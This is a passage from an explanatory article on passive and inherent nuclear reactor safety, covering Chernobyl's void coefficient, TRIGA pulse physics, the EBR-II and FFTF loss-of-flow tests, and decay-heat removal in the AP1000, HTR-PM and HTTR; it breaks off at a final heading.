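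This works only if the designers do not put too much water in the core. Water also absorbs neutrons, and if there is too much of it, absorbing neutrons affects reactivity more than slowing them does. Heating then starts what DOE calls "a dangerous cycle", in which the water becomes less dense, reactivity and power rise, and the extra heat makes the water less dense still.

### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl were RBMKs, a Soviet design that used graphite as the moderator and cooled the core with boiling water. Because the graphite slowed the neutrons, the water mostly absorbed them, so replacing water with steam could raise reactivity. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam. If it is positive, extra power makes more steam, which raises the power further.

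According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the reactor's void coefficient changed sign as the fuel aged. Losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by two dollars in a core of fresh fuel. In the mixture of old and new fuel that the reactor normally ran on, it would have raised reactivity by four to five dollars, far beyond prompt critical. The design documents gave a negative coefficient for both conditions. The change came partly from operators removing fixed absorbers as the fuel burned up, which the design allowed. In normal operation, other feedbacks, such as the heating of the fuel, still outweighed the effect of the steam and kept the reactor stable.

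On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's unit 4 ran a test at low power, with so many control rods withdrawn that the void coefficient became strongly positive and outweighed the other feedbacks. The water entering the core was close to its boiling point. When the turbine shut off, the four pumps it powered slowed, so the flow dropped and more of the water turned to steam.

The scram that followed probably made matters worse. Each rod had graphite hanging below its absorbing section, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the lower part of the core, so reactivity rose there before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The IAEA thinks the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", although it lists other faults that could have started a very similar accident.

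Nobody had planned a response to this state, but people had been warned about part of it. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the scram effect in 1983. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people widely believed that the conditions for the effect would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl did not know that withdrawing rods could turn the feedback positive. They thought the rule requiring a minimum number of rods in the core was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number in the core, and no automatic shutdown depended on it.

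### A pulse that stops itself

Negative feedback is especially effective in TRIGA reactors. The American company General Atomics designed them for training, research and making isotopes, and its customers have installed about 60 worldwide. According to the IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, the crucial design choice was to mix the uranium with zirconium hydride, whose hydrogen moderates neutrons inside the fuel.

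In zirconium hydride fuel, each hydrogen atom vibrates in a cage of four zirconium atoms and can gain or lose energy only in steps of about 0.14 electronvolts. A slow neutron has about 0.025 electronvolts. When the fuel is hot, more of the hydrogen atoms are vibrating, so a slow neutron is more likely to gain a step of energy from one of them. It then travels further before being captured and is more likely to escape into the surrounding water. In a steel-clad TRIGA core, this effect accounts for about 65% of the negative temperature coefficient. Leakage from the core as a whole accounts for about 20%, and the Doppler effect for 15%. The response is almost immediate because the hydrogen heats up along with the uranium, so it doesn't depend on heat reaching the water.

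The effect is so reliable that operators use it to produce short bursts of neutrons. *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* (Ravnik, 2026) describes how they bring the reactor to criticality at about 100 watts, then use compressed air to fire one control rod out of the core in a tenth of a second. The reactor goes prompt critical and its power rises sharply until the heat in the fuel cancels the reactivity added by removing the rod.

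A short calculation, known as the Fuchs-Nordheim model, predicts how hot the fuel gets. It treats the core as a single point, ignores delayed neutrons, and assumes that the rod is fully out before the fuel warms and that no heat leaves the fuel during the pulse. Let P be the power, θ the rise in average fuel temperature, C the heat capacity of the fuel, l the neutron lifetime, and α the reactivity lost per degree. Then

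dP/dt = P × (ρ − β − αθ) / l

dθ/dt = P / C

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dP/dθ = (C / l) × (ρ − β − αθ)

The starting power is so small that it can count as zero. Integrating from there gives

P = (C / l) × [(ρ − β)θ − αθ²/2]

The power peaks when θ reaches (ρ − β)/α, because the feedback has then cancelled everything above prompt critical. But a reactor at peak power is still heating its fuel. The temperature overshoots, reactivity keeps falling, and the power returns to zero when

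θ = 2(ρ − β) / α

For a two-dollar pulse, ρ − β is 0.007. With α at 0.0001 per °C, the fuel has warmed by 70 °C at the peak of the pulse and by 140 °C at the end. These temperature rises don't depend on C or l, so a shorter neutron lifetime makes the pulse taller and narrower, but the fuel ends up at the same temperature.

The IAEA reproduces the record of a 1.994-dollar pulse fired on 9 January 2003. It reached 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the steady full power of a small TRIGA, and stayed above half that level for 21.7 milliseconds. For this width, the model gives 3.5 × l/(ρ − β), or 21.6 milliseconds. The whole pulse released 12.55 megajoules, about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and from that energy the model gives a peak of 508 megawatts. The recorded temperature peaked at 259 °C. The formula gives 160 °C for fuel starting at 20 °C, but this is an average, and the fuel near the middle of the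 core heats up more. The model is less accurate for larger pulses. At three dollars it overestimates the peak power and energy by about 20%, because it doesn't account for hot fuel needing more heat for each further degree.

The feedback ends the pulse but does not shut down the reactor. The rod is still out, so reactivity comes back as the fuel cools, and the power would settle at whatever level kept the fuel hot enough to cancel the reactivity. Operators therefore scram the reactor about five seconds after the pulse. Hundreds of neutron generations pass during the pulse, and no scram could act fast enough to limit it.

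### How much reactivity there is to add

Nothing in the formula sets a maximum temperature. If ρ − β doubles, so does the temperature rise. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, part of a safety analysis for an American TRIGA, uses the formula in reverse to find how much reactivity the fuel can take. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion* assumes that the hottest spot warms 3.69 times as much as the average and must stay below 1,100 °C. For fuel that starts at T₀, this gives

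ρ − β = α × (1,100 − T₀) / (2 × 3.69)

In the worst case, with old fuel starting at 200 °C and an α of only 0.0000555, the answer is 0.0068. A dollar equals 0.0075 in this reactor, so the limit is 1.90 dollars in total. The analysis is deliberately pessimistic because it ignores how the coefficient strengthens as the fuel heats up. The IAEA reports that standard TRIGA fuel has withstood many four-dollar pulses, and General Atomics was licensed to pulse its prototype with five dollars. Other fuels withstand much less. In the American SPERT experiments in Idaho, about 2.40 dollars damaged a core with aluminium-uranium alloy plates, and 3.60 dollars violently destroyed one.

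Feedback therefore limits the temperature only if something else limits the reactivity. Kansas State University's *Reactor Description*, from the safety analysis of its own TRIGA reactor, uses "inherent safety" to mean that the fuel automatically lowers reactivity as it heats up. It uses "complete safety" to mean that all the reactor's spare reactivity can be added at once without causing an accident. Complete safety depends on how much fuel the owner loads as well as on the fuel's response to heat.

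The university's reactor has interlocks that prevent a pulse from starting when power is above 10 kilowatts and stop an operator from withdrawing more than one rod at a time. These are active protections, and somebody had to think of each mistake they prevent. A small fuel loading is a stronger protection. If a core contains only two dollars of spare reactivity, its rods cannot add three, whatever combination of faults moves them. This is Kletz's advice to keep a small stock, applied to reactivity. The small loading also lets the university do without some detection, since its operating rules do not require a trip on high fuel temperature or on a fast rise in power.

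There are reasons to keep more spare reactivity in a reactor, just as there are reasons to keep a larger stock of chemicals in a plant. Fuel burns up, experiments absorb neutrons, and a hotter core needs more spare reactivity to reach full power. When Kansas State applied to run its reactor at up to 1,250 kilowatts instead of 250, its plans included extra fuel, a fourth control rod, and a pulse rod worth three dollars of reactivity instead of two.

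### Switching off the pumps

A TRIGA pulse begins with too much reactivity, but a power reactor can also overheat at normal reactivity if it loses its cooling. On 3 April 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl accident, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory tested this case on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, in front of an international group of reactor experts. They cut off the reactor's cooling twice, both times from full power and without letting the usual trips shut it down.

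EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. It was a fast reactor, which means it had no moderator. Its fuel was a uranium alloy in thin steel-clad pins, and its coolant was liquid sodium. The core, the two main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank holding about 340 cubic metres of sodium. A secondary sodium loop carried heat from the tank to the steam generators. The main feedback was thermal expansion. As the core and its supports warmed, they spread the fuel slightly apart, and more neutrons leaked out.

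*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how the team prepared for these tests over two years. The team ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at about a sixth of full power, and compared the measured temperatures with predictions before each harder test. For the final runs, the operators held the reactor at full power, bypassed the trips that respond to a loss of flow, installed a special trip in their place, and cut power to the pumps.

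As the sodium flowed more slowly past the fuel, each litre of it got hotter. The structures around the fuel warmed and expanded, reactivity became negative, and power fell. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* (1987) that the core temperature peaked about 90 seconds after the pumps tripped, then fell well below the peak as the chain reaction died away. By then the sodium was circulating without pumps, driven by its own heat. The test damaged neither the core nor the plant.

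The height of that peak depended on how quickly the pumps stopped. Sodium in the core heats up within seconds of a drop in flow, but the steel around it warms and expands more slowly, so power falls later than flow does. If the pumps slow gradually, power can fall almost as fast as flow. The predictions for the hottest fuel cladding, which include an allowance for uncertainty, show how much the pumps' stopping time matters.

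| Test | Starting power | Time for the pumps to stop | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 100% | 600 seconds | 604 °C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 seconds | 672 °C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 seconds | 713 °C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 seconds | 774 °C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 seconds | 802 °C |

The normal temperature limit for faults expected during a plant's lifetime was 715 °C. Test 39 stayed below this limit, but test 45 exceeded it even though a small battery-powered auxiliary pump kept running. To justify tests 44 and 45, the team heated fuel in furnaces and ran a special fuel assembly hot until its cladding failed. These experiments showed that the fuel could briefly survive above the normal limit.

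Test 45 represented a power cut at EBR-II itself. Engineers had modified the pump drives so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set, whose spinning mass kept the pump turning for about 95 seconds. Test 39 represented a future plant with heavier machinery than EBR-II had, so an electronic controller slowed the pumps over 300 seconds. Test 39's milder result therefore shows what a better design could do, not what EBR-II would have done in a blackout.

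### Metal and oxide fuel

Most power reactors use uranium oxide instead of metal. Oxide fuel does worse in a loss-of-flow accident, and the reason is that it has a stronger negative feedback of the wrong kind. Chang and colleagues divide the feedback into three parts:

change in reactivity = A × ΔP + B × Δ(P/F) + C × ΔT_in

P and F are power and flow as fractions of their normal values, and T_in is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The ratio P/F determines how much the sodium warms as it passes through the core. All three coefficients are negative. Coefficient A comes mainly from the temperature of the fuel, and B mainly from the sodium and the structures it heats.

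With the control rods fixed, the reactor settles when the total change is zero. Suppose T_in stays constant and power falls from full to almost nothing. Then A × (−1) + B × (P/F − 1) = 0, which gives

P/F = 1 + A/B

In EBR-II, A/B was between 0.1 and 0.25. Sodium normally entered the core at 371 °C and left at 473 °C, a rise of 102 °C. After a loss of flow the rise would therefore settle at 112 to 128 °C, only slightly more than normal. If A/B were 2, the rise would settle at 306 °C and the sodium would leave at 677 °C.

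Oxide fuel moves a reactor towards the second case because it conducts heat poorly. At full power, the fuel has to be much hotter than the sodium for the heat to flow out. When power drops, the fuel cools by hundreds of degrees and captures fewer neutrons, so the reactivity it had suppressed returns. The sodium has to get hotter to cancel this added reactivity. Metal fuel conducts heat so well that it is never much hotter than its coolant, so it adds little reactivity when it cools.

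The strong fuel coefficient that ends a TRIGA pulse becomes a handicap when the fault is a loss of cooling, because negative feedback opposes changes in power in both directions, including a fall that the operators want. Before choosing how strong each feedback should be, a designer has to know which family of accidents matters most, but does not need to know which particular fault will start one.

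### Blocking the way out for the heat

The afternoon test reproduced a loss of heat sink, an accident in which the main pumps keep running but heat cannot leave the tank. The team cut power to the secondary pump and applied a reverse voltage to stop the remaining flow. It also prevented the reactor's shutdown coolers from opening automatically. This one test could represent many faults, because a failed feedwater pump, a stuck valve or a fault in the steam plant can at worst stop heat from leaving the tank.

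The tank was so large that even at full power the sodium would have warmed by only about 10 °C a minute. As warmer sodium entered the core, the supporting structures expanded and power fell.

A single division shows how warm the sodium had to get. Raising EBR-II from zero to full power used up about 0.30 dollars of reactivity in feedback, so the inlet sodium had to take away the same amount to bring power back to zero. Each degree Fahrenheit of warming at the inlet removed 0.004 dollars:

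0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C

Planchon and colleagues also print the coefficient as 0.0022 dollars per °C, which is a conversion error. It should be 0.0072, because a change of 1 °C is a change of 1.8 °F. The printed value would give a temperature rise of 136 °C, more than three times the correct figure. Chang and colleagues give about 0.007 dollars per °C and report that power approached zero in the test when the inlet was 45 °C above its starting temperature.

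With the power gone, sodium leaves the core at almost the same temperature as it enters, about 413 °C by this estimate, which is 60 °C cooler than when it leaves in normal operation. The measured temperature at the top of the core fell from the start and never overshot, so the hottest part of the reactor moved further from dangerous temperatures during this accident. Decay heat would keep warming the tank if nothing removed it, but far more slowly.

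### What the tests still relied on

The engineers did not rely on feedback alone. They added a special trip that would have scrammed the reactor if two of four temperature signals from an instrumented fuel assembly had gone too high. The control rods might have been needed in the high-power tests, because calculations showed that feedback alone would not have kept temperatures within limits if both pumps had stopped abruptly instead of coasting down. For the riskier runs, the team added a computer that compared the pumps' speed with the plan and would have dropped a rod if they slowed too fast.

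The operators also switched off the motors that move the control rods, because a rod that withdrew during the test could "easily overpower" the feedbacks, as Planchon and colleagues put it. The normal trips would not have helped. They are set for normal flow, and a reactor with hardly any flow can overheat at a power far below the setting of its overpower trip. The reactor's usual detectors did not cover this state, which the team discovered because it was looking for such gaps.

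EBR-II showed that feedback can handle a loss of cooling, even from a cause nobody has listed, as long as the pumps slow gradually and nothing adds reactivity. It did not test an overpower accident. Chang and colleagues proposed to deal with overpower accidents by keeping less reactivity in the rods, much as TRIGA owners can limit their fuel loading. Operators would instead adjust power by changing the flow and temperature of the sodium.

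That proposal had its own hazard, because the negative coefficient meant that cold sodium raised the power. The worst controller failure the team found was a surge in the secondary loop, which would overcool the tank. If the surge began at low power and low flow, and a temperature trip also failed, the reactor could overheat. The surge would develop slowly enough for an operator to step in, but the operator would again have to notice it.

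A successful test also shows only how the plant behaved in its condition that day. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inherent Safety Response* acknowledges that full-scale accident tests are practical only for the first reactor of a design, and that later copies may have manufacturing errors or develop faults with age. It describes how operators can check these later reactors in service by making small changes to flow, temperature and rod position and using the response to estimate how the reactor would behave in an accident. This is a form of detection, but operators have years rather than seconds to find a problem.

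### Larger reactors

EBR-II had a very small core, and small cores leak neutrons easily. If the sodium boiled away, even more would leak out and reactivity would fall sharply. In a large fast reactor leakage matters less, and losing sodium from the core can raise reactivity, as losing water did at Chernobyl. Brookhaven National Laboratory raised this problem in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of two proposed American designs. Van Tuyle, Slovik and colleagues (1989), in *Summary of Advanced LMR Evaluations*, confirmed most of the designers' calculations but warned that extrapolating from EBR-II "is not a trivial process".

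One of the designs, General Electric's PRISM, had four electromagnetic pumps. These have no heavy moving parts to keep them going, so separate spinning machines would supply the coastdown. If one pump lost its coastdown during a loss of flow without a scram, the safety margin almost disappeared. The other design, SAFR, got part of its feedback from hot sodium lengthening the control-rod drives and pushing the rods further into the core. A jammed set of rods could therefore block the scram and weaken the feedback meant to replace it.

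Engineers ran larger-scale tests at the Fast Flux Test Facility, a reactor in Washington State that produced 400 megawatts of heat. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) reports a series of loss-of-flow tests without scram, starting from up to half power. The engineers had added nine gas expansion modules around the edge of the core. Each is a tube with a closed top and gas trapped inside. While the pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the tube to a level above the core, and the sodium reflects escaping neutrons back. When the pumps stop, the gas pushes the sodium down and the neutrons escape.

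In a measurement before the tests, the nine modules together removed about 1.31 dollars of reactivity, a quarter less than calculated. In the test from half power, the sodium leaving the hottest fuel assembly peaked at about 510 °C. This was a good result for the modules, but their effect was so much larger than the core's own feedback that the test revealed little about that feedback. Lucoff wanted further tests without the modules. The modules also respond only to a loss of pump pressure, so they would not help if a rod withdrew while the pumps were running.

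### The price of sodium

Much of EBR-II's tolerance came from its coolant. Sodium boils at about 880 °C at ordinary pressure, so the tank did not have to be pressurised. Water in a power reactor stays liquid at 300 °C only under high pressure, and if a pipe breaks, much of it flashes to steam and leaves the core short of coolant. Sackett points out in *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (1997) that a sodium reactor cannot lose its cooling in this way and does not need the complex equipment that water reactors carry for that accident. Sodium also conducts heat very well and does not corrode the steel around it.

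However, hot sodium burns in air, and it reacts violently with water to produce hydrogen. The designers of EBR-II put the primary circuit inside the tank so that leaks from its joints would run back into the pool. The secondary loop kept water away from the radioactive sodium, but the loop's sodium had to pass close to water in the steam generators. The designers used double-walled tubes there, so that a crack in one wall would not let the two liquids meet. EBR-II never had a steam-generator leak in three decades of operation, but by Sackett's account very few other sodium-cooled power plants matched that record.

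## Cooling a shut-down reactor without pumps

Feedback or a scram can stop the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. This decay heat melted fuel at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, in both cases after the control rods had stopped the chain reaction. Most reactors remove it with pumps, which need electricity. Some newer designs instead use the weight of cold water, or let the heat escape through the wall of the reactor vessel.

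### How much heat remains

In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out how the heat from fission fragments declines. Engineers still use a version of their formula for quick estimates:

P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table gives the formula's results for two reactors that have run at full power for a year. One produces 200 megawatts of heat, like the Chinese reactor described below, and the other produces 3,400 megawatts, like a large power reactor.

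| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | 200 MW reactor | 3,400 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 7.5 MW | 127 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 2.0 MW | 34 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 0.89 MW | 15 MW |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 0.64 MW | 11 MW |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 0.26 MW | 4.4 MW |

The formula is only a fit, and engineers use more detailed tables to license a plant, but it shows why a few minutes of emergency cooling are not enough. The heat drops quickly at first and then very slowly, because t^−0.2 halves only when t becomes 32 times as large. Over the first three days, the larger reactor gives off about 3.9 million megajoules, enough to heat and boil away some 1,500 tonnes of cold water.

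### Flow without a pump

Natural circulation can carry this heat away if the cooler is higher than the core. Water heated in the core expands and rises through one pipe, while denser water from the cooler sinks through another. If the two columns have height H and densities D_cold and D_hot, the pressure that drives the flow is

Δp = (D_cold − D_hot) × g × H

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Water at 50 °C has a density of about 988 kilograms per cubic metre, and at 90 °C about 965. In a loop 10 metres high, the driving pressure is therefore 23 × 9.81 × 10, or about 2,200 pascals. This is 2% of atmospheric pressure. The main pumps of a large water-cooled reactor supply a few hundred times as much.

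To find the flow, write the density difference as D × e × ΔT, where e is the fraction by which the water expands per degree and ΔT is the temperature difference between the columns. In turbulent flow, friction uses up a pressure of R × m², where m is the mass flow and R depends on the pipes. In steady flow the two pressures are equal:

D × e × ΔT × g × H = R × m²

The water also has to carry away the heat Q, so Q = m × c × ΔT, where c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. Substituting for ΔT gives

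m³ = (D × e × g × H × Q) / (c × R)

The flow therefore grows as the cube root of the heat, Q. If Q falls to an eighth of its value, the flow only halves, and the temperature difference falls to a quarter. When the core produces more heat, the flow increases without any instrument measuring the change.

Cooling without pumps leaves very little margin for obstacles. In the 10-metre loop, the driving pressure can lift water by only about 23 centimetres. A pocket of gas deeper than that at the top of the loop would stop the circulation, even if every pipe and valve were intact. A pump would probably push the gas through.

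### Three days in an AP1000

The AP1000 is a large pressurised-water reactor from the American company Westinghouse whose core produces 3,400 megawatts of heat. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes what should happen if the plant can no longer cool the core through its steam generators, for example because it has lost electricity.

A heat exchanger sits in a large tank of water inside the containment, the steel vessel that encloses the reactor. The pipe from the reactor to the exchanger is always open. Compressed air normally holds the valves on the return pipe shut, so the exchanger stays full of water at about the tank's temperature. The valves open on a control signal or if the air supply fails.

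Once they open, cold water sinks out of the exchanger and hot water rises from the reactor to replace it. The exchanger is higher than the reactor's main pipes, so circulation continues after the pumps stop. Because the water in the exchanger starts cold, the initial driving force is much stronger than in the example above. Water at 50 °C is roughly 300 kilograms per cubic metre denser than pressurised water at 320 °C, which gives a driving pressure of about 30,000 pascals for every 10 metres of height.

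After about two hours the water in the tank begins to boil. The steam spreads through the containment, condenses on the cool steel wall and runs down into a gutter, which returns it to the tank. The gutter normally drains to a sump, so valves in that drain have to close before the water can return to the tank. The cycle can repeat for as long as enough of the condensed water gets back. Engineers later had to re-examine the assumption that enough would. Within 36 hours the reactor's water should cool to about 216 °C.

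All this heat still has to leave the containment. Air enters through openings in the surrounding concrete building, rises past the hot steel containment vessel and escapes at the top. A second tank, on the roof, drains by gravity onto the outside of the vessel, where the water evaporates. The tank holds enough water for 72 hours, six times the upper end of the IAEA's typical range for a grace period, and then somebody has to refill it. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes the cooling inside the containment as lasting "for an indefinite period of time", but only this inner cycle can continue that long without help.

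A broken pipe requires more steps, because the reactor loses water as well as cooling. Two tanks of cold water just above the reactor's pipes drain into it first, and compressed gas then pushes in water from two more. The large tank inside the containment can also drain into the reactor, but only after automatic valves release the reactor's steam to lower the pressure. A pressurised-water reactor normally runs at about 150 atmospheres, while 10 metres of water exerts only about one.

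The AP1000 needs no pumps for this cooling, but it needs valves to change position once and batteries to power the signals. This puts much of the system in the IAEA's category D. The exchanger's valves are a partial exception, since a loss of compressed air opens them without anyone detecting an accident. Gas in the exchanger's inlet pipe is one threat to natural circulation, so the design includes gas detectors at the pipe's high point and valves that operators can open by hand to release the gas. Staff can therefore find this problem before they need natural circulation.

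### Heat through a wall

A pebble-bed reactor can shed its decay heat without opening a valve. The largest in operation is the HTR-PM, a plant with two reactors and one turbine at Shidao Bay in Shandong, China. Its fuel is a heap of graphite balls 6 centimetres across. According to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, each ball contains about 12,000 particles of uranium oxide, each coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide. These layers hold in radioactive fission products up to a tested limit of about 1,620 °C. In normal operation, helium carries the heat to a steam generator.

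Helium is a poor fluid for natural circulation. At 40 times atmospheric pressure, its density falls by only about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre between 395 °C and 850 °C, so a 10-metre column would supply a little over 100 pascals of driving pressure. Natural circulation can move some heat around inside the reactor vessel but does not remove it from the vessel. If the helium blowers stop, heat passes from one fuel ball to the next by conduction and radiation, then through the surrounding graphite to the steel vessel.

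The reactor vessel radiates heat to a wall of water-cooled panels. *Study on the Influence of Ambient Temperature and RPV Temperature* (2025), which simulates this equipment, finds that moving air carries less than 20% of the heat across the gap. The warmed water rises by natural circulation to a cooler in a tower, where naturally circulating air removes the heat. The simulation calculates the flow by balancing buoyancy against friction, as in the derivation above.

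This system removes much more heat when the vessel overheats, because the heat a surface radiates grows as the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the vessel warmed from its usual 200 °C to 400 °C while the panels stayed at 60 °C, radiation would carry about five times as much heat to them. The panels also work all the time, so nobody has to recognise an accident and switch them on, but the plant constantly loses a small amount of useful heat as a result.

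Each reactor has three sets of panels, and any two should be able to remove 1.2 megawatts of heat. By the Way-Wigner formula, a reactor that has been running at 200 megawatts produces more than 1.2 megawatts of decay heat for about the first eight hours after shutdown. The graphite absorbs the surplus and warms up slowly.

The water in the panels would boil at about 131 °C, although the simulation showed no boiling with two sets working, even at extreme vessel temperatures. Winter is a harder problem. If the reactor is cool and the air very cold, the water can freeze and crack the pipes. The system needs no operators during an accident, but they may have to take one or more sets out of service in very cold weather.

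### Cutting the power at Shidao Bay

Engineers tested one of the two HTR-PM reactors on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, according to Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation*. Each was producing 200 megawatts of heat. In each test, they cut power to the helium blower and the pump that feeds water to the steam generator, then let the reactor cool without emergency cooling.

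Temperatures were recorded for 50 hours. Duckett, in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, reports that they initially rose to about 900 °C, then fell and levelled off. The peak was about 700 °C below the limit for the fuel particles. The news agency NucNet reports that temperatures were stable within 36 hours. Earlier demonstrations of this kind used much smaller reactors, such as the German AVR, which produced 46 megawatts of heat.

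The German safety organisation GRS accepts the result but describes its limits in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*. Cutting the power and isolating the steam generators triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods. The tests therefore showed that the plant could lose its decay heat passively, but not whether it could do so if the rods failed to move. The engineers also controlled the helium pressure to protect the equipment.

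That second condition matters because the hardest cooling accident for this kind of reactor begins with a leak. When the helium escapes, it can no longer spread heat within the core, and the fuel and vessel may reach their highest temperatures. GRS thinks simple calculations can show that passive cooling is still enough. Engineers simulated such an accident at the AVR in the 1980s, and the experiment, described in Kruger and Cleveland's *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiment at the AVR Gas-Cooled Reactor*, provides some support. But nobody has run the test on a reactor the size of the HTR-PM. The tests at Shidao Bay also began at 80% of each reactor's design power of 250 megawatts, and the decay heat would be a quarter higher at full power.

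Other hazards have little to do with decay heat. If air gets into the core, it can oxidise the hot graphite. GRS considers serious early air ingress relatively unlikely, because it would take two simultaneous leaks, placed so that air could flow through the reactor as through a chimney. Water is a more difficult problem because the steam side of the steam generator is at higher pressure than the helium, so a broken tube pushes water or steam towards the core. Water increases reactivity, corrodes the graphite and can open the reactor's safety valves. The designers put the steam generator lower than the core and provided ways to isolate it and relieve its pressure. At least some of these defences have to act after the leak begins, so they depend on someone having foreseen the leak.

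The HTR-PM also has no pressure-tight containment building. Its designers rely on the fuel particles' coatings to hold in most of the radioactive material, and expect small releases through filters in some accidents. GRS therefore rejects the label "inherently safe" for the reactor as a whole, citing the IAEA's advice from 1991, and prefers to say it has inherently safe characteristics. This seems right, because the tests provide strong evidence about one accident, overheating after a loss of power, but almost none about a broken steam tube.

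### A reactor that starts again

Japanese engineers ran a harder test on their High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), leaving the control rods where they were. The 30-megawatt reactor uses helium and coated fuel particles like the HTR-PM, but its graphite comes in six-sided blocks instead of balls. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which took place on 28 and 29 March 2024 and began at full power. The operators switched off all three helium circulators and locked the rods in position. They also delayed the trips for low flow and raised the helium temperature that would cause a trip.

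The core warmed, and feedback brought the power below 1% in about 13 minutes. It stayed there until about 14 hours after the circulators stopped, when the reactor became critical again without operator action. Power climbed to about 2.5%, fell back and settled at 1.2%. The operators dropped the control rods after 16.5 hours.

In *NEA HTTR LOFC Project Test#3 Benchmark Results*, Kile, Balestra and Strydom (2024) explain that the reactor restarts because reactivity returns as the fuel cools and as xenon-135 decays. Xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly, forms from the decay of another fission product. In a running reactor, neutrons destroy it almost as fast as it forms. When the chain reaction stops, the xenon builds up for several hours and then decays, and the reactivity it was suppressing returns until the reactor is critical. The core then warms until feedback balances the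 reactivity again.

The team's calculations had predicted the restart, so this was not an unforeseen state. They had also predicted that power would settle below 1%, slightly lower than the actual 1.2%. The difference did no harm, because the cooling panels around the vessel were removing about 0.7 megawatts, while the chain reaction produced 0.36 and decay heat could have added at most about 0.16. The vessel cooled throughout the test and never approached its limit of 440 °C. The fuel blocks contain no thermometers, so fuel temperatures had to be calculated. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) gives about 800 °C once power had settled, half the fuel's design limit of 1,600 °C.

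The HTTR's panels, however, are an active system, and the pumps that drive their water kept running during the test. A small flow of helium from the purification system also continued through the core. The test showed that the reactor can survive a failure of its rods and circulators together, but not that it can survive without any powered cooling.

JAEA tried that on 28 January 2022, starting from 9 megawatts. Operators stopped the circulators, left the rods in place, shut off the panels' pumps and closed valves so that the water could not circulate naturally either. Kile and colleagues report that the test lasted only 155 minutes. Heat radiating from the vessel brought the panels' pipes to their temperature limit, and the operators shut the reactor down before it could become critical again. The Nuclear Energy Agency, which coordinates the project, implies on its page *LOFC* that the reactor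 became critical again and then settled in all three of the project's tests. Kile and colleagues had the data from the 2022 test and were modelling it in detail, so their account is more credible.

When the 2022 test ended, the fuel was in no danger, but the pipes outside the vessel could not withstand the heat. Natural circulation in the panels would not have helped much. In an earlier JAEA trial, the flow rose briefly after the pumps stopped, then fell, and did not cool the tubes. The HTR-PM's panels, by contrast, were designed for natural circulation from the start. Water that circulates well in one layout may hardly move in another, so a designer cannot make a cooling system passive simply by removing its pumps.

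### What a low power density buys

The HTR-PM produces about 3.2 megawatts in each cubic metre of its core, about a thirtieth as much as a conventional pressurised-water reactor. This low power density is what allows its decay heat to escape through the wall. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly, the centre is hotter than the edge by

ΔT = q × r² / (4λ)

where q is the heat produced per cubic metre, r the radius and λ the thermal conductivity. The HTR-PM's core is about 3 metres across. One day after shutdown from full design power, q is 0.44% of 3.2 megawatts, or about 14,000 watts per cubic metre. If the bed of balls conducts 20 watts per metre for each degree, a plausible value when it is hot, the centre is about 400 °C hotter than the edge.

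With thirty times the power density, the same formula gives 12,000 °C, so the core would melt long before conduction could carry the heat away. Doubling the radius instead would give 1,600 °C. A designer cannot make this kind of reactor more powerful just by widening the core or raising its power density. The reactor's developers, quoted in POWER Magazine, therefore describe limits on module power, power density and core diameter as the basis of the design.

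The limit on output protects the core whether the blowers stop because of a power cut, a broken shaft or a cause nobody foresaw. It is also expensive, because matching the AP1000's heat output would take about fourteen reactors of the HTR-PM's size, each with its own vessel, steam generator and blower. Their combined core volume would be more than 1,000 cubic metres, compared with about 35 for the AP1000. According to the developers, the HTR-PM's electricity costs about 20% more than that of commercial pressurised-water plants in China. They expect mass production and sales of steam to eliminate the difference, which is possible but unproven.

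Westinghouse kept the high power density and used tanks, valves and a steel shell to remove the heat. Its design produces far more electricity per reactor, but more things have to work correctly during an accident, and the plant needs more water after three days.

### Where such reactors stand in late 2026

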